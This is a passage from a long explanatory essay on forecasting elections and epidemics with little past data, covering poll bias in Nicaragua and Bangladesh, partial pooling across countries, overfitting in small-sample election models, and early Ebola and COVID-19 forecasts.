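The two camps' polls differed even when they interviewed people at nearly the same time. In early October 1989 ECO had Ortega ahead by 29% to 21%, and within two weeks CID-Gallup had Chamorro ahead by 40% to 29%. Among people who named one of the two, each poll gave its leader 58%. The February vote split 57 to 43 for Chamorro. ECO had polled only in towns, but when it added the countryside in November, it found the Sandinistas even further ahead there.

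Bischoping and Schuman suspected that people's answers depended on whose side they thought the interviewer was on. To test this, they had interviewers ask about the vote in the same way but record the answers with a pen marked for the Sandinistas, a pen marked for UNO or a neutral one. Respondents who saw the UNO pen favoured Chamorro, and those who saw either of the other two favoured Ortega. The neutral pen matters most because ordinary professional pollsters carry one. People in Nicaragua apparently assumed that a stranger with no visible allegiance was on the government's side.

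Among other criticisms of Bischoping and Schuman's study, the political scientist Leslie Anderson said that the pens had signalled the parties by colour. Bischoping and Schuman replied in *Pens, polls, and theories* (1994) that none of her criticisms was accurate or fair, and that they had used capital letters rather than colours. Letters are easier to interpret than colours, which could mean several things to a respondent.

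John Booth, another political scientist, reviewed the Nicaraguan polls in 1994. He estimated that one in six people who told neutral-seeming pollsters they would vote for Ortega voted for Chamorro, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How We're Like Nicaragua in 1990, and How We're Not* (2012). That estimate fits the Washington Post and ABC News poll well. Moving a sixth of Ortega's 48% to Chamorro puts them both at 40%. Ortega received almost exactly that share, and Chamorro would reach her actual 54.7% if she also won about three quarters of the remaining 20% of respondents, who had been undecided or had chosen someone else.

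### Fear, courtesy or a late change of mind

Some observers blamed fear of reprisals, and others blamed a polite habit of telling visitors what they seem to want to hear. Marvin Saballos, who ran the polling firm Logos, had argued throughout the campaign that people were tailoring their answers to the politics they assumed the interviewer held. He compared them to the hero of *El Güegüense*, an old Nicaraguan comedy, who baffles the colonial authorities with wordplay. If people were being polite, UNO's pollsters should have overstated Chamorro's lead, as the Sandinistas' pollsters overstated Ortega's. If people feared reprisals from the government, UNO's pollsters should have heard the truth. CID-Gallup's figures and the accuracy of DOXA, a Venezuelan firm that Nicaraguans took to be on the opposition's side, suggest that fear was the cause, though a few polls are weak evidence.

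Caution toward interviewers distorts polls most when people trust the ballot box more than the interviewer. Schuman argued this in 1990 to explain why polls had been accurate in El Salvador and Guatemala, whose governments were far more violent than Nicaragua's. He suggested that people there distrusted pollsters and election day equally, and so gave the same guarded answer in polls and at the ballot box. Most Nicaraguans, by contrast, expected their votes to count. In late 1989, three pollsters with different ties found that between 72% and 77% of respondents expected an honest election.

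Surveys in Benin showed the same bias. *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Voter Behavior* (Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2019) compared survey answers from villages with the official results there and found that people overreported both turnout and votes for the incumbent.

ECO argued that its polls in Nicaragua had been right when it took them. Its researchers said that many wavering voters went to Ortega's closing rally on 21 February because of a rumour that he would end the military draft, and turned against him when he didn't. ECO supported this with interviews after the election, but people who had misled its interviewers in February could do so again in March. The rector of the university that had paid for the polls rejected this theory and said the polls had been wrong. A late change may well have added to Chamorro's margin. But it would have affected all polls taken in the same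 week similarly, so it can't explain why polls split by sponsor, or why CID-Gallup had her ahead in October.

In East Germany, late change is a much better explanation. The country held its only free parliamentary election on 18 March 1990, four months after the Berlin Wall opened. Most observers expected the Social Democrats (SPD) to win, and polling in early February put them above half of the vote, but they received 21.9%. The Alliance for Germany, a group of conservative parties backed by the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, won 48%.

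The polls overstated support for the SPD, an opponent of the former ruling party. Fear of the old regime doesn't explain this, because it would have inflated support for that party instead. Turnout was 93%, so the gap can't have come from SPD supporters staying at home. The Alliance was formed only on 5 February, so the early polls measured opinion before voters knew what their choices would be. Kohl then campaigned at huge rallies and, days before the vote, promised to exchange small savings at one West German mark for each East German mark. Many observers had also relied on the fact that Saxony and Thuringia were strongholds of the left before 1933, a base rate nearly sixty years old.

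### No past vote and no turnout model

Pollsters in older democracies can weight their samples to match the last election result. In a new democracy, that result is missing or unreliable. In Bangladesh, the BNP officially won 12% of the vote in 2018, but ballot boxes were stuffed the night before, and the party boycotted the next election. In Nicaragua, Ortega won 67% in 1984, when part of the opposition boycotted. Weighting to these results would have pulled polls toward a government that had already fallen in Bangladesh and one that was about to lose in Nicaragua.

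Pollsters may lack current population data. Nicaragua's last census dated from the early 1970s, before a revolution, two wars and heavy emigration, and several pollsters based their quotas for age, sex and region on projections from it. Booth notes that even Managua had no current map of its dwellings.

The ban on the Awami League created a similar gap in Bangladesh. The party had won between 30% and 48% of the vote in every election held under a neutral caretaker government, so its supporters could decide the result. EASD found that 80% of them would vote for the BNP. Innovision found that 33% would, and that half were undecided or might stay at home. Pollsters could not check either figure against those earlier elections, because the Awami League had stood in all of them.

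Turnout was just as hard to judge. Of IILD's respondents, 92% said they would vote, but only 59.4% of registered voters did, so about a third of those who promised to vote must have stayed at home. This could have produced IILD's error even if respondents were honest about which party they supported, but only if turnout differed greatly between the two sides. By a rough calculation that leaves out the undecided, about 73% of the BNP supporters who promised to vote would have had to vote, compared with about 51% of the Jamaat supporters. Uneven turnout seems unlikely to explain the whole error.

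Pollsters in older democracies face milder versions of these problems because voters there usually choose among much the same parties at each election. In Nicaragua, by contrast, Ortega's vote fell by 26 points in six years. Comparative research gives pollsters little warning of such swings. Pallmeyer describes two studies of Latin America with conflicting findings on the economy's role. Karen Remmer (1991) found that economic crisis and party structure together accounted for 67% of the variation in how far votes moved between elections. Kenneth Roberts and Erik Wibbels (1999) looked at 43 presidential elections in 16 countries and found no significant effect of growth or inflation. Some forecasters instead use polling errors from elections elsewhere to correct a country's polls statistically.

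### Questions that don't need a record

If people hide their vote from interviewers, pollsters can have them mark a paper ballot and put it in a box. Two Nicaraguan polls did this in 1989. Univision, a Spanish-language television network, had Ortega ahead by 40% to 39% in October, and Greenberg-Lake had him ahead by 44% to 27% around the end of November. ECO, which asked people openly in mid-November, found the Sandinistas ahead by 23 points in the towns and 39 in the countryside. The secret ballot may have reduced the bias, but the samples differ too much to be sure, and neither secret-ballot poll had Chamorro ahead. Respondents may also have doubted that their ballots were secret, because Nicaraguan houses offered little privacy from family or neighbours.

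Less sensitive questions gave better clues. Booth found that ratings of Ortega did not differ between polls that had him ahead and polls that had Chamorro ahead, and that many people who said they would vote for him disliked him or his record. In Greenberg-Lake's January poll, 58% thought that UNO would end conscription and 25% thought that the Sandinistas would. Cirilo Otero of Itztani, the firm that did the fieldwork, said afterwards that he had given too much weight to the question about voting.

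A pollster can also repeat the pen experiment within an ordinary survey by randomly varying who the interviewer appears to work for. If the answers change, the pollster learns before the election that interviewer effects are large. The experiment does not show which answers are true, so the pollster still has to judge which side people feel safer naming.

Another remedy is to ask people who they think will win. In October 2025 the firm Keymakers Consulting asked 1,342 Bangladeshis this question. Nearly 66% named the BNP and about 26% named Jamaat, according to Prothom Alo's *66pc say BNP will win the most seats in the election*. Polls of voting intention were much less clear at the time. The two parties were level at 30% each in one poll that finished that month. In another, the BNP had 20% and Jamaat 17%, with nearly half of the respondents undecided or unwilling to answer. The BNP won about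 four months later, as most people in the Keymakers survey had expected.

The sample was poor, however, covering ten areas and including only people aged 18 to 55 who could read a newspaper and were likely to vote. Respondents predicted which party would win the most seats, not how many it would win, and a 66% share of respondents does not mean a 66% chance of winning. The winner was also fairly easy to guess because, with the Awami League banned, the BNP was the only one of the two main contenders that had ever led a government.

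American polls have predicted winners better by asking people who they expect to win than by asking how they intend to vote. *Forecasting Elections* (2011), by David Rothschild and the economist Justin Wolfers, compared the two questions in state-level presidential contests from 1952 to 2008. The answers pointed to different winners in 77 contests, and the expectation question was right in 60 of them. The paper's explanation is that respondents draw on the views of friends and family as well as their own, roughly as if each had polled twenty of them. For the same reason, the question can work even with an unrepresentative sample.

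That explanation also suggests when expectation surveys should fail. In Nicaragua, people who planned to vote for Chamorro had reason to keep quiet, so their friends did not know, but everyone could see the size of Ortega's rallies and the published polls. Envío describes an overwhelming belief, shared by UNO's own leaders, that the Sandinistas would win. The day after the election, it reports, a woman who had voted for UNO sobbed to a friend, "We lost!" An expectation survey would have repeated the polls' mistake. According to Envío, the belief also changed votes, because some people backed Chamorro only to reduce a victory for Ortega that they took for granted.

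## Can elections in other countries stand in for the missing record?

Secret ballots and questions about who will win may improve a poll, but a forecaster still needs to know how far the improved poll is likely to miss. In a country without earlier elections, the only past polling errors available come from other countries. Partial pooling is a formula for deciding how much weight to give those errors and how quickly to reduce it once the country has results of its own.

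### Weighing one election against many countries

Suppose a forecaster has collected polling errors from many countries, and defines bias as the number of points by which polls overstate the government's lead. The average over all countries is zero, but each country has its own usual bias, and these vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, written τ. Within a country, the bias also varies from one election to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 points, written σ. For a country with n past elections, the estimated bias is

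m + w × (b − m), where w = n/(n + σ²/τ²).

Here m is the average over all countries and b is the average over the country's own elections. The weight w is 0 when the country has no record and approaches 1 as elections accumulate. It rises faster when results vary a lot between countries and little within each country, because a single result is then a better guide to the country.

The estimated polling bias for a country with no record is the average, zero. Either the country or its next election may be unusual, so the typical error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. If the country then votes and the polls overstate the government's lead by 6 points, the weight on that result is 1/(1 + 9/16) = 0.64, and the estimate becomes 0.64 × 6 = 3.84 points. The country's usual bias is still uncertain, with a variance of (16 × 9)/(16 + 9) = 5.76, and the next election adds its own variance of 9. The typical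 error for that election is √14.76, or about 3.8 points.

| Past elections in the country | Weight on its own record | Typical error for the next election |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 64% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 78% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 95% | 3.1 |

The typical error can never fall below the 3-point variation between elections, so the first election brings more than half of the possible improvement. The typical error would still be 5 points for a forecaster who ignored that result and 4.2 points for one who assumed that the whole 6-point bias would recur.

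The choice greatly affects the probabilities. If the government's candidate leads the polls by 4 points before the country's first election, she has a 79% chance of winning. If she has the same lead before the second election, and polls overstated the government's lead by 6 points in the first, partial pooling cuts her expected lead to 0.16 points and her chance of winning to 52%. Subtracting all 6 points would cut her chance to 32%.

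FiftyPlusOne's n/(n + 5) rule for house effects has the same form. The 5 means that the variance among one firm's polls is five times the variance between firms.

### How much countries differ

The 4 and the 3 in the example are invented, and the right values are hard to know. *Towards a New Ontology of Polling Inaccuracy* (Tudor, 2023) offers some evidence from 11,832 polls of 497 elections in 83 countries. Tudor divided the variation in polling error into differences between elections, between countries and between polls. For the bias toward or against the leading party, elections accounted for 47% of the variation when he ignored differences between countries and 34% when he separated them out. By subtraction, countries account for roughly 13%.

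With those shares, the weight on a country's first result would be 13/(13 + 34), or 28%, so a bias of 6 points would justify a correction of only 1.7 points. The size of a country's errors, regardless of direction, persists more from one election to the next. For the average absolute error, the same subtraction attributes about 36% of the variation to countries and 27% to elections, so the weight would be 57%. A forecaster in a young democracy can therefore learn more from one past election about how wide to make the range than about which way to shift it.

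The average also depends on which foreign countries it includes. In some of Tudor's countries, polls missed by less than 5 points on average, and in others by more than 20. Polls in Europe generally had the smallest errors, and those in Kyrgyzstan and Indonesia had the largest. An average over mostly European elections would make a first election elsewhere look much more predictable than it is.

A first election may also be harder to poll than later ones in the same country. *A Moving Target*, a study of British polling that also draws on 400 elections in 50 countries, attributes between half and two thirds of the international variation in polling error to differences between elections. It suggests that the most likely cause is political instability, especially change since the previous election. It cites Sohlberg and Branham, who found in 2020 that elections with large changes in party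 support are particularly hard to poll, and in a first free election nearly all party support is new.

### One model for elections everywhere

Forecasters can also borrow evidence about which candidates tend to win. In *Improving election prediction internationally*, Kennedy, Wojcik and Lazer (2017) pooled more than 500 direct elections for a national leader in 86 countries. They forecast whether the governing side's candidate, either the sitting leader or a successor, would win. According to Medrano, in *"Political Polls are Trash." Science*, they left out elections the incumbent had no real chance of losing.

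The researchers' predictors included the state of the economy, the level of democracy, whether the sitting leader was running and whether the country had good relations with the United States. Quartz's *Polling is still the best predictor of election results* lists two more, whether a reliable poll existed and whether it had the governing party ahead. The researchers used a machine-learning program to find the combination of predictors that best matched past winners. In out-of-sample tests, their models correctly predicted 80% to 90% of winners.

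The models also forecast elections before they were held. They correctly predicted 10 of 11 winners in Latin America in 2013 and 2014, and 29 of 36 in a later worldwide test, according to Northeastern University's *Study*, a news report on the research. These live tests are the best evidence for the models, since nobody could have adjusted the models to fit results that did not yet exist. But the tests are small, and 29 correct out of 36 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

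Polls added most of the accuracy beyond what incumbency provides. In one test, the model was right about 80% of the time with polling data and about 65% without it. A model that used only recent polls was right in about 86% of 96 elections. For a second model, which forecast the margin as well as the winner, the team combined 4,331 polls from 146 rounds of voting with political and economic variables, so that the same poll lead could count differently in different settings. The paper concludes that, with such adjustments, polls are a robust predictor even in developing states. The model's forecasts of margins were less reliable than its forecasts of winners. Before the 2016 American election, it forecast that Hillary Clinton would win the popular vote by about 7 points, and she won it by about 2.

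Sitting leaders were more likely to win, but new candidates from the same party had no such advantage. Good relations with the United States also helped incumbents, possibly because such relations bring aid and political support. Economic growth and unemployment were weaker predictors than the researchers had expected, although they do help to predict American elections. This is awkward for structural models, most of which assume that voters reward or punish governments for the economy.

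### Always picking the incumbent

An accuracy of 80% may be impressive or worthless, depending on how often the governing side wins. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012) quotes an earlier paper's argument that incumbents win about nine in ten American congressional races, so a competent forecaster has to beat 90%, not the 50% of a coin toss. If the governing side won 60% of the elections that Kennedy and colleagues tested, a model that is right 80% of the time makes half as many mistakes as someone who always picks the governing side. If that side won 75%, the model makes a fifth fewer mistakes, and if it won 80%, the model makes just as many.

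The true figure for national leaders is probably nearer to 60% than to 90%. Kennedy and colleagues included many elections in which the sitting leader wasn't running and left out those that incumbents could not lose. The lower figure also fits the results of their model without polls, which was right only about 65% of the time. That model had information on incumbency, so it should do at least about as well as a rule of always picking the incumbent's side. If the rule also scores about 65%, adding polls removes roughly two fifths of its errors.

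The rule of always picking the incumbent's side can do badly in a young democracy. In Argentina, where the military gave up power in 1983, the rule would have been right in three or four of the eight presidential elections from 1989 to 2019. The governing side won in 1995, 2007 and 2011 and lost in 1989, 1999, 2015 and 2019. The result in 2003 depends on which of three Peronist candidates counts as the government's.

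Models without polls can end up close to the rule of always picking the incumbent. Open Nuclear Network's *Electoral Victory Forecasting* describes a global model built on REIGN, a dataset with monthly records of leaders, elections and coups in about 200 countries since 1950. The model also uses economic and weather data, but no polls. Its most important predictor is how long the leader and regime have been in power. It was right in 69.58% of out-of-sample cases, and its mistakes were mostly defeats that it had forecast as victories. Always picking the incumbent may do nearly as well, because the dataset includes elections in autocracies, where incumbents rarely lose. The model's designers suggest reading its forecasts alongside specialist knowledge of the country.

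### Weighting polls in Latin America

If polls contribute most of the accuracy, improving the polling average might help a forecaster more than adding economic variables. *A two-stage model to forecast elections in new democracies* (Bunker, 2020) takes this approach for 11 Latin American countries. The first stage weights each poll by the firm's accuracy in earlier elections, the poll's sampling error and how close it is to the vote. The second stage treats the weighted polls as noisy readings of a party's true support, which drifts over time. It updates its estimate with each new poll, extends the trend to election day and simulates the election thousands of times. The method puts less emphasis on house effects (each firm's consistent bias) than models for older democracies, because polling firms in newer democracies come and go.

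Bunker tested the model on the first rounds of 26 presidential elections. Its average error was 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 for the polls, and it beat the polls in every election. The model reduced the error by about a fifth, but reweighting polls can't help much if all the polls in a country are wrong in the same direction.

*Forecasting Two-Horse Races in New Democracies* (Bunker, 2022) applied the model to a new kind of vote, the Chilean plebiscite of October 2020. Chileans decided whether they wanted a new constitution and whether a fully elected convention should write it. Both questions were on the same ballot, and mostly the same firms polled them.

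| | Result | Model's forecast | Model's error | Error of a 30-day polling average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution | 78.3% | 76.2% | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Fully elected convention | 79% | 64.2% | 14.8 | 19.7 |

The model's advantage over the polling average on the new constitution is probably smaller than it looks. The model leaves out undecided respondents, but the polling average of 69.4% seems to include them. About a tenth of respondents were undecided, and without them the average would be about 77%, slightly closer to the result than the model's forecast.

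Every firm's last poll on the convention was too low, by 4 to 40 points. Bunker argues that the question was at fault rather than the model. Voters knew less about it, 93% of campaign donations went to the other question, and more than 400,000 people left it blank or spoiled it, compared with fewer than 40,000 on the other. Chilean law also bans publishing polls in the last 15 days, so the model couldn't have registered a late shift. This explanation is plausible, but a forecaster working before the vote would have had only the model's earlier record, an average error of less than 3 points in four Chilean presidential elections. The error on the convention was five times that. Elections in the same country were a poor reference class for a question about constitutional procedure.

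Bunker sensibly gave any firm polling in Chile for the first time the same rating as the worst-rated firm. Two foreign firms that were new in 2020, Numen and StatKnows, were by far the least accurate on both questions. But this rule works only if some firms have a record. In a country's first election every firm is new, so they all get the same rating, and the weights depend only on sample size and date. The surveys in Bangladesh showed that a large, recent poll can still be badly wrong.

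### Fitting a model to nine elections

A forecaster may prefer to rely on one country's own elections, however few, because they share its parties and history. Ratto and Lewis-Beck (2022) did this in *Argentinian Elections* for Argentina's nine presidential and 19 legislative elections from 1983 to 2019. Their structural model forecasts the governing party's vote share from economic growth in the year before the election and public satisfaction with the government six months before it. They compared this model with one based on polls taken three to six months ahead.

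The structural model had a median error of 2.76 points when the researchers fitted it to the presidential elections alone. When they then used it to forecast each election from only the elections before it, the median error rose to 11.91 points.

The one-step-ahead tests of the Argentine model began in 1999, when only three presidential elections had taken place since the return to democracy. The model has three numbers to set, a starting level and a slope for each of its two predictors, growth and satisfaction. With three elections, some choice of these numbers will almost always match every result exactly, even if neither predictor affects votes. This is overfitting, in which a model matches accidental features of the cases used to build it and therefore does worse on new ones.

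Overfitting causes trouble even if the theory behind a model is correct. The table applies standard regression formulas to a model with two predictors that really drive the vote. The calculation assumes that the predictors follow a bell curve and that results scatter around the true relationship with a standard deviation of 5 points, the figure Ratto and Lewis-Beck found for all 28 elections.

| Past elections used | Typical error on those elections | Typical error on the next election |
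|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 points | 9.5 points |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 28 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

A model fitted to fewer elections appears to match past results better but forecasts less accurately. The Brazilian modeller mentioned earlier had this problem, with five or six elections to work from. According to Americas Quarterly, his model included incumbency and the economy as well as polls.

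Testing many predictors makes the problem worse. If a modeller tests 20 irrelevant variables at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to predict the vote.

Ratto and Lewis-Beck dealt with the shortage by pooling presidential and legislative elections in one structural model, with a fixed adjustment of about 6 points for presidential ones. Its median error when forecasting one step ahead was 3.07 points, slightly better than the 3.29 of a similar pooled model based on polls. Both figures are lower than the models' errors on the elections used to build them, which is more likely luck than skill. Leaving out one election at a time and forecasting it from the rest gives more believable errors of 5.05 points for the structural model and 6.73 for the poll-based one.

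They also published forecasts for the legislative elections of 2021. The polling model gave the governing party 35% of the vote, and the structural model gave it 28% to 30%. The researchers preferred the structural forecast, but the party received about a third of the vote, so the polling model was closer. One election is weak evidence that the polling model is better, and the structural model used growth from 2020, when the pandemic caused a slump that voters may not have blamed on the government.

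Other modellers have split elections into regions to get more data. Mathieu Turgeon and Lucio Rennó, for example, modelled Brazilian presidential elections since 1994 using results from 27 states (Ratto, Lewis-Beck and Bélanger, 2022, *Forecasting Elections in Latin America*). With a correlation of 0.2 between states, 27 states provide only as much information as about four independent results per election, by the formula that Grimmer and colleagues used for American states.

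Researchers have also tried models of this kind in Mexico and Ghana. Mexico has held only five presidential elections since 2000, counting that year's, when the party that had governed for 71 years first lost. Ghana has held nine since it returned to multiparty voting in 1992. Lewis-Beck, Kenny and colleagues (2025), in *Election forecasting*, present both countries as examples of the potential and difficulties of such models. With so few elections, any model with more than one or two predictors would be vulnerable to the errors in the table.

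### Elections without an incumbent

All these structural models forecast whether the government will stay in power, so they only work when a government is standing for re-election. The National Elections Database's *Codebook*, for instance, defines a turnover of power as the defeat of the incumbent candidate or party. A first election may have no incumbent. A model of incumbent victory could not have forecast Bangladesh's 2026 election, because neither main contender was the incumbent.

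When a government has no clear candidate, researchers can choose a substitute, but the choice affects the result. Ratto and Lewis-Beck's nine presidential elections include Argentina's in 1983, when the outgoing government was a military junta with no party on the ballot. For 2003 they counted Carlos Menem as the governing party's candidate because he led its largest faction. The sitting president, Eduardo Duhalde, backed another Peronist, Néstor Kirchner, who became president when Menem withdrew before the runoff. The model could therefore count the 2003 election as a defeat or a victory for the government, depending on which candidate the researchers chose.

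The global pattern would have given mixed signals about Daniel Ortega's chances in Nicaragua's 1990 election. He was the sitting president, which usually helps, but he was on hostile terms with the United States, which usually hurts.

A model can also go wrong when parties are new or missing, even if the election has a clear incumbent. Two parties had dominated Spain's national politics for decades before the 2015 election, when two newer ones, Podemos and Ciudadanos, took a large share of the vote. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) compares two structural models on that election. A conventional model missed the governing party's share by 4.4 points but the Socialists' share by 25.1. One likely reason is that voters who left one large party had mostly gone to the other in the past. The paper's own model, designed for competition from new parties,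 missed the Socialists' share by 0.8 points.

Banning a major party creates the same problem in reverse. Foreign elections are little help in predicting where its voters will go, since that depends on how they feel about the remaining parties.

The tests by Kennedy and colleagues give some reason to rely on polls here. Their polls-only model was right 87.9% of the time when the incumbent was running and 86.3% over all elections, so polls seem to be only slightly less accurate without a familiar candidate. But all of those elections still had a governing side and polls good enough to use.

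## What can be forecast in the first weeks of a new epidemic?

Forecasters facing a new epidemic, like those facing a first election, have no earlier outcomes of the same kind to learn from, but they know much more about the mechanism. Infections pass from person to person, so forecasters can build a structural model before the disease has any history. The model still needs numbers, such as how many people each patient infects, and in the first weeks forecasters have to estimate these from a few unreliable case counts.

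### The simplest transmission model

The simplest model sorts a population of N people into three groups. S people are susceptible, meaning that they could still catch the disease, I people are infected and can pass it on, and the rest have recovered or died. Suppose that each infected person would infect β others a day if everyone else were susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Then, each day,

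β × I × S/N people become infected, and I/D people recover or die.

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, which here is β × D × S/N. The epidemic grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so the reproduction number is simply β × D, written R₀, and infections grow exponentially. They double every

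0.693 × D/(R₀ − 1) days,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

If people stay infectious for 10 days, an R₀ of 1.35 gives a doubling time of 20 days, and an R₀ of 1.23 gives 30 days. We can rarely distinguish the two from early case counts. The difference hardly matters for next week's forecast, but after 120 days the first epidemic has doubled six times and the second four.

| Days ahead | Growth if cases double every 20 days | Growth if cases double every 30 days | Ratio of the two forecasts |
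|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.27-fold | 1.18-fold | 1.08 |
| 14 | 1.62-fold | 1.38-fold | 1.18 |
| 28 | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.38 |
| 120 | 64-fold | 16-fold | 4 |

In this model, growth slows only because infected people meet fewer susceptible ones. With an R₀ of 1.35, the number of infected people peaks once 26% of the population has caught the disease. Real epidemics can start to decline much earlier. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia reported 10,678 cases, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016), which is about 0.25% of its population. The epidemic ended there because transmission fell, which the simple model cannot forecast.

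### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 Ebola cases. The next month, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, with projections from a spreadsheet model built at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. If this continued "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", the two countries would have about 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015.

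The better-known figure of 1.4 million is the 550,000 multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. The researchers calculated the 2.5 by comparing the model's estimate of hospital beds in use on a single day in August with experts' estimates for the same day.

CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) reports a total of 22,092 cases by 25 January 2015, including Guinea. The final count for the three countries was 28,616. The forecast of 550,000 is the right one to compare with the January total, since both leave out unreported cases, and it was about 25 times too high. The forecast depended heavily on the doubling time. Going from 8,000 to 550,000 cases in 112 days means doubling every 18 days. With a doubling time of 30 days, the same starting point would have led to about 106,000 cases.

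Yet the CDC's figure was a projection rather than a forecast in the usual sense. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes forecasts, which aim to predict what will happen, from projections, which describe what could happen under stated assumptions. Meltzer and colleagues' model gave half a million cases by 20 January without additional interventions, but an epidemic almost over by that date if 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December.

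A conditional projection can be scored only if its condition holds, and this one's didn't. A large international response followed, and communities became more aware of the disease and changed their behaviour. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) credits the early projections with helping to bring about the international response. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the estimates had called them "a warning and a call to action". Epidemic forecasting is often likened to weather forecasting, but an epidemic, unlike a storm, can weaken because people respond to the forecast. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) lists human behaviour among the complications of forecasting epidemics.

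That is only a partial defence of the model. In one of the intervention scenarios, which began to expand treatment on 23 September, new cases still peaked at 1,335 a day. At that rate Liberia and Sierra Leone would have passed their reported total for the whole epidemic, 24,802, in 19 days. The scenario was hypothetical and the real response may have been faster, but other teams' predictions were also too high. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a review of published Ebola predictions in which only 37% were between 0.5 and 1.5 times the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven "best case" predictions were higher than the actual toll. It is a strong assumption that people will go on behaving as before when a deadly disease is spreading around them.

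The first two weeks of the CDC's projection can be scored, because conditions had little time to change. Using data up to 28 and 29 August, the model overestimated Liberia's total on 9 September by 9% and underestimated Sierra Leone's on 13 September by 7%. These running totals include the cases already known, so the percentage errors in new cases were larger.

### Weekly forecasts from Sierra Leone

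Epidemic forecasts, unlike election forecasts, can be checked against new outcomes every week. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, scored the forecasts they had made for the Western Area of Sierra Leone, where the epidemic lasted 27 weeks. Their model had the usual groups, plus one for people who were infected but not yet infectious. They also let the transmission rate drift from day to day, so that the model could follow changes in behaviour without representing their causes. They estimated that the reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 1.3 in early November and 0.3 by early February.

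The calibration check uses the percentile at which each week's actual count fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. A small p-value is evidence that the spread is uneven. The table gives the results for the best version of the model and compares its average error, in cases per week, with the error from assuming that the latest weekly count would repeat.

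| Weeks ahead | p-value for calibration | Average forecast probability above the actual count | Model's error | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 56% | 42 | 47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 60% | 65 | 61 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 65% | 93 | 71 |

At four weeks the p-value was below 0.01 for every version. By five weeks, 72% of the forecast probability lay above the actual count. From the second week on, a forecast of no change gave a closer single guess than the model did, although its ranges were much too narrow. A standard model with one fixed transmission rate was far worse than either, with an error of 130 cases at one week and 210 at three.

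These figures somewhat overstate how well the forecasts did during the epidemic, because Funk and colleagues picked the best of 16 versions afterwards. The version whose forecasts they published at the time was poorly calibrated at every horizon. They point out that the ranking of the versions hardly changed from very early on, so weekly scoring would have exposed the problem. Forecasters can therefore build a short track record during an epidemic, though it applies only to short horizons.

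### A contest on simulated outbreaks

Comparing Ebola models after the epidemic was difficult because teams had made their predictions on different dates and from different data. In late 2015, Viboud and colleagues avoided this problem by running a contest on four simulated outbreaks. They generated the outbreaks with a detailed simulation of households in Liberia, then added reporting errors and gaps to the data. Eight teams made forecasts at five points in each outbreak, without seeing one another's work.

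The table gives the average percentage error of forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead, over all four outbreaks. An ensemble combines several models' forecasts.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical extrapolation of recent weeks | 57% |
| Middle-ranked team | 40% |
| Best team | 30% |
| Ensemble, plain average of the eight teams | 30% |
| Ensemble weighted by accuracy at earlier points | 27% |
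| The simulation that produced the data, refitted to the noisy version | 24% |

Even forecasters who had the right model would have missed by about a quarter (bottom row), because the data were noisy and the starting conditions unknown. The weighted ensemble's error was close to that. The ensemble's advantage over the plain average was small, and such weights can be unreliable. In forecasts of the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2019, accuracy in one phase did not clearly predict accuracy in the next, according to *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic*.

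Complex models were no more accurate than simple ones. Two of the three most accurate models had only two parameters, but so did the least accurate. Those two were fitted only to the recent part of the outbreak, while the least accurate, a standard S-shaped growth curve, had to fit every week since the first. Adding a third parameter, which allowed growth slower than exponential, improved the curve considerably. Complex models were still needed for other purposes, such as forecasting by county or comparing interventions.

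The teams were overconfident as a group. Their ranges should have contained the outcome half the time but did so 38.6% of the time, with individual teams varying from 0% to 82.5%.

At the first of the five forecasting points, forecasts of the outbreak's final size were off by 260% to 800%. The teams' estimates of the reproduction number at that stage ranged from 1.0 to 2.7, when the true value was between 1.5 and 1.6. In the simple model with a 10-day infectious period, that range runs from no growth to cases doubling every four days. By the second point, just before the peak, most final-size forecasts were within 20%, but policymakers told Viboud and colleagues that an early forecast of the final size was among the things they most wanted.

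In the fourth outbreak, which interventions failed to control, reporting noise produced a false dip in cases. Most models treated it as a real decline and forecast a peak. The typical error in the timing of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other three. Real outbreaks are probably harder to forecast, since these teams knew which published model had generated the data.

### Experts in the spring of 2020

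When COVID-19 reached the United States, expert judgement was available before large modelling efforts. McAndrew and Reich surveyed specialists in disease modelling 13 times between February and May 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). Forty-one people took part, about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weights, a method called a linear pool.

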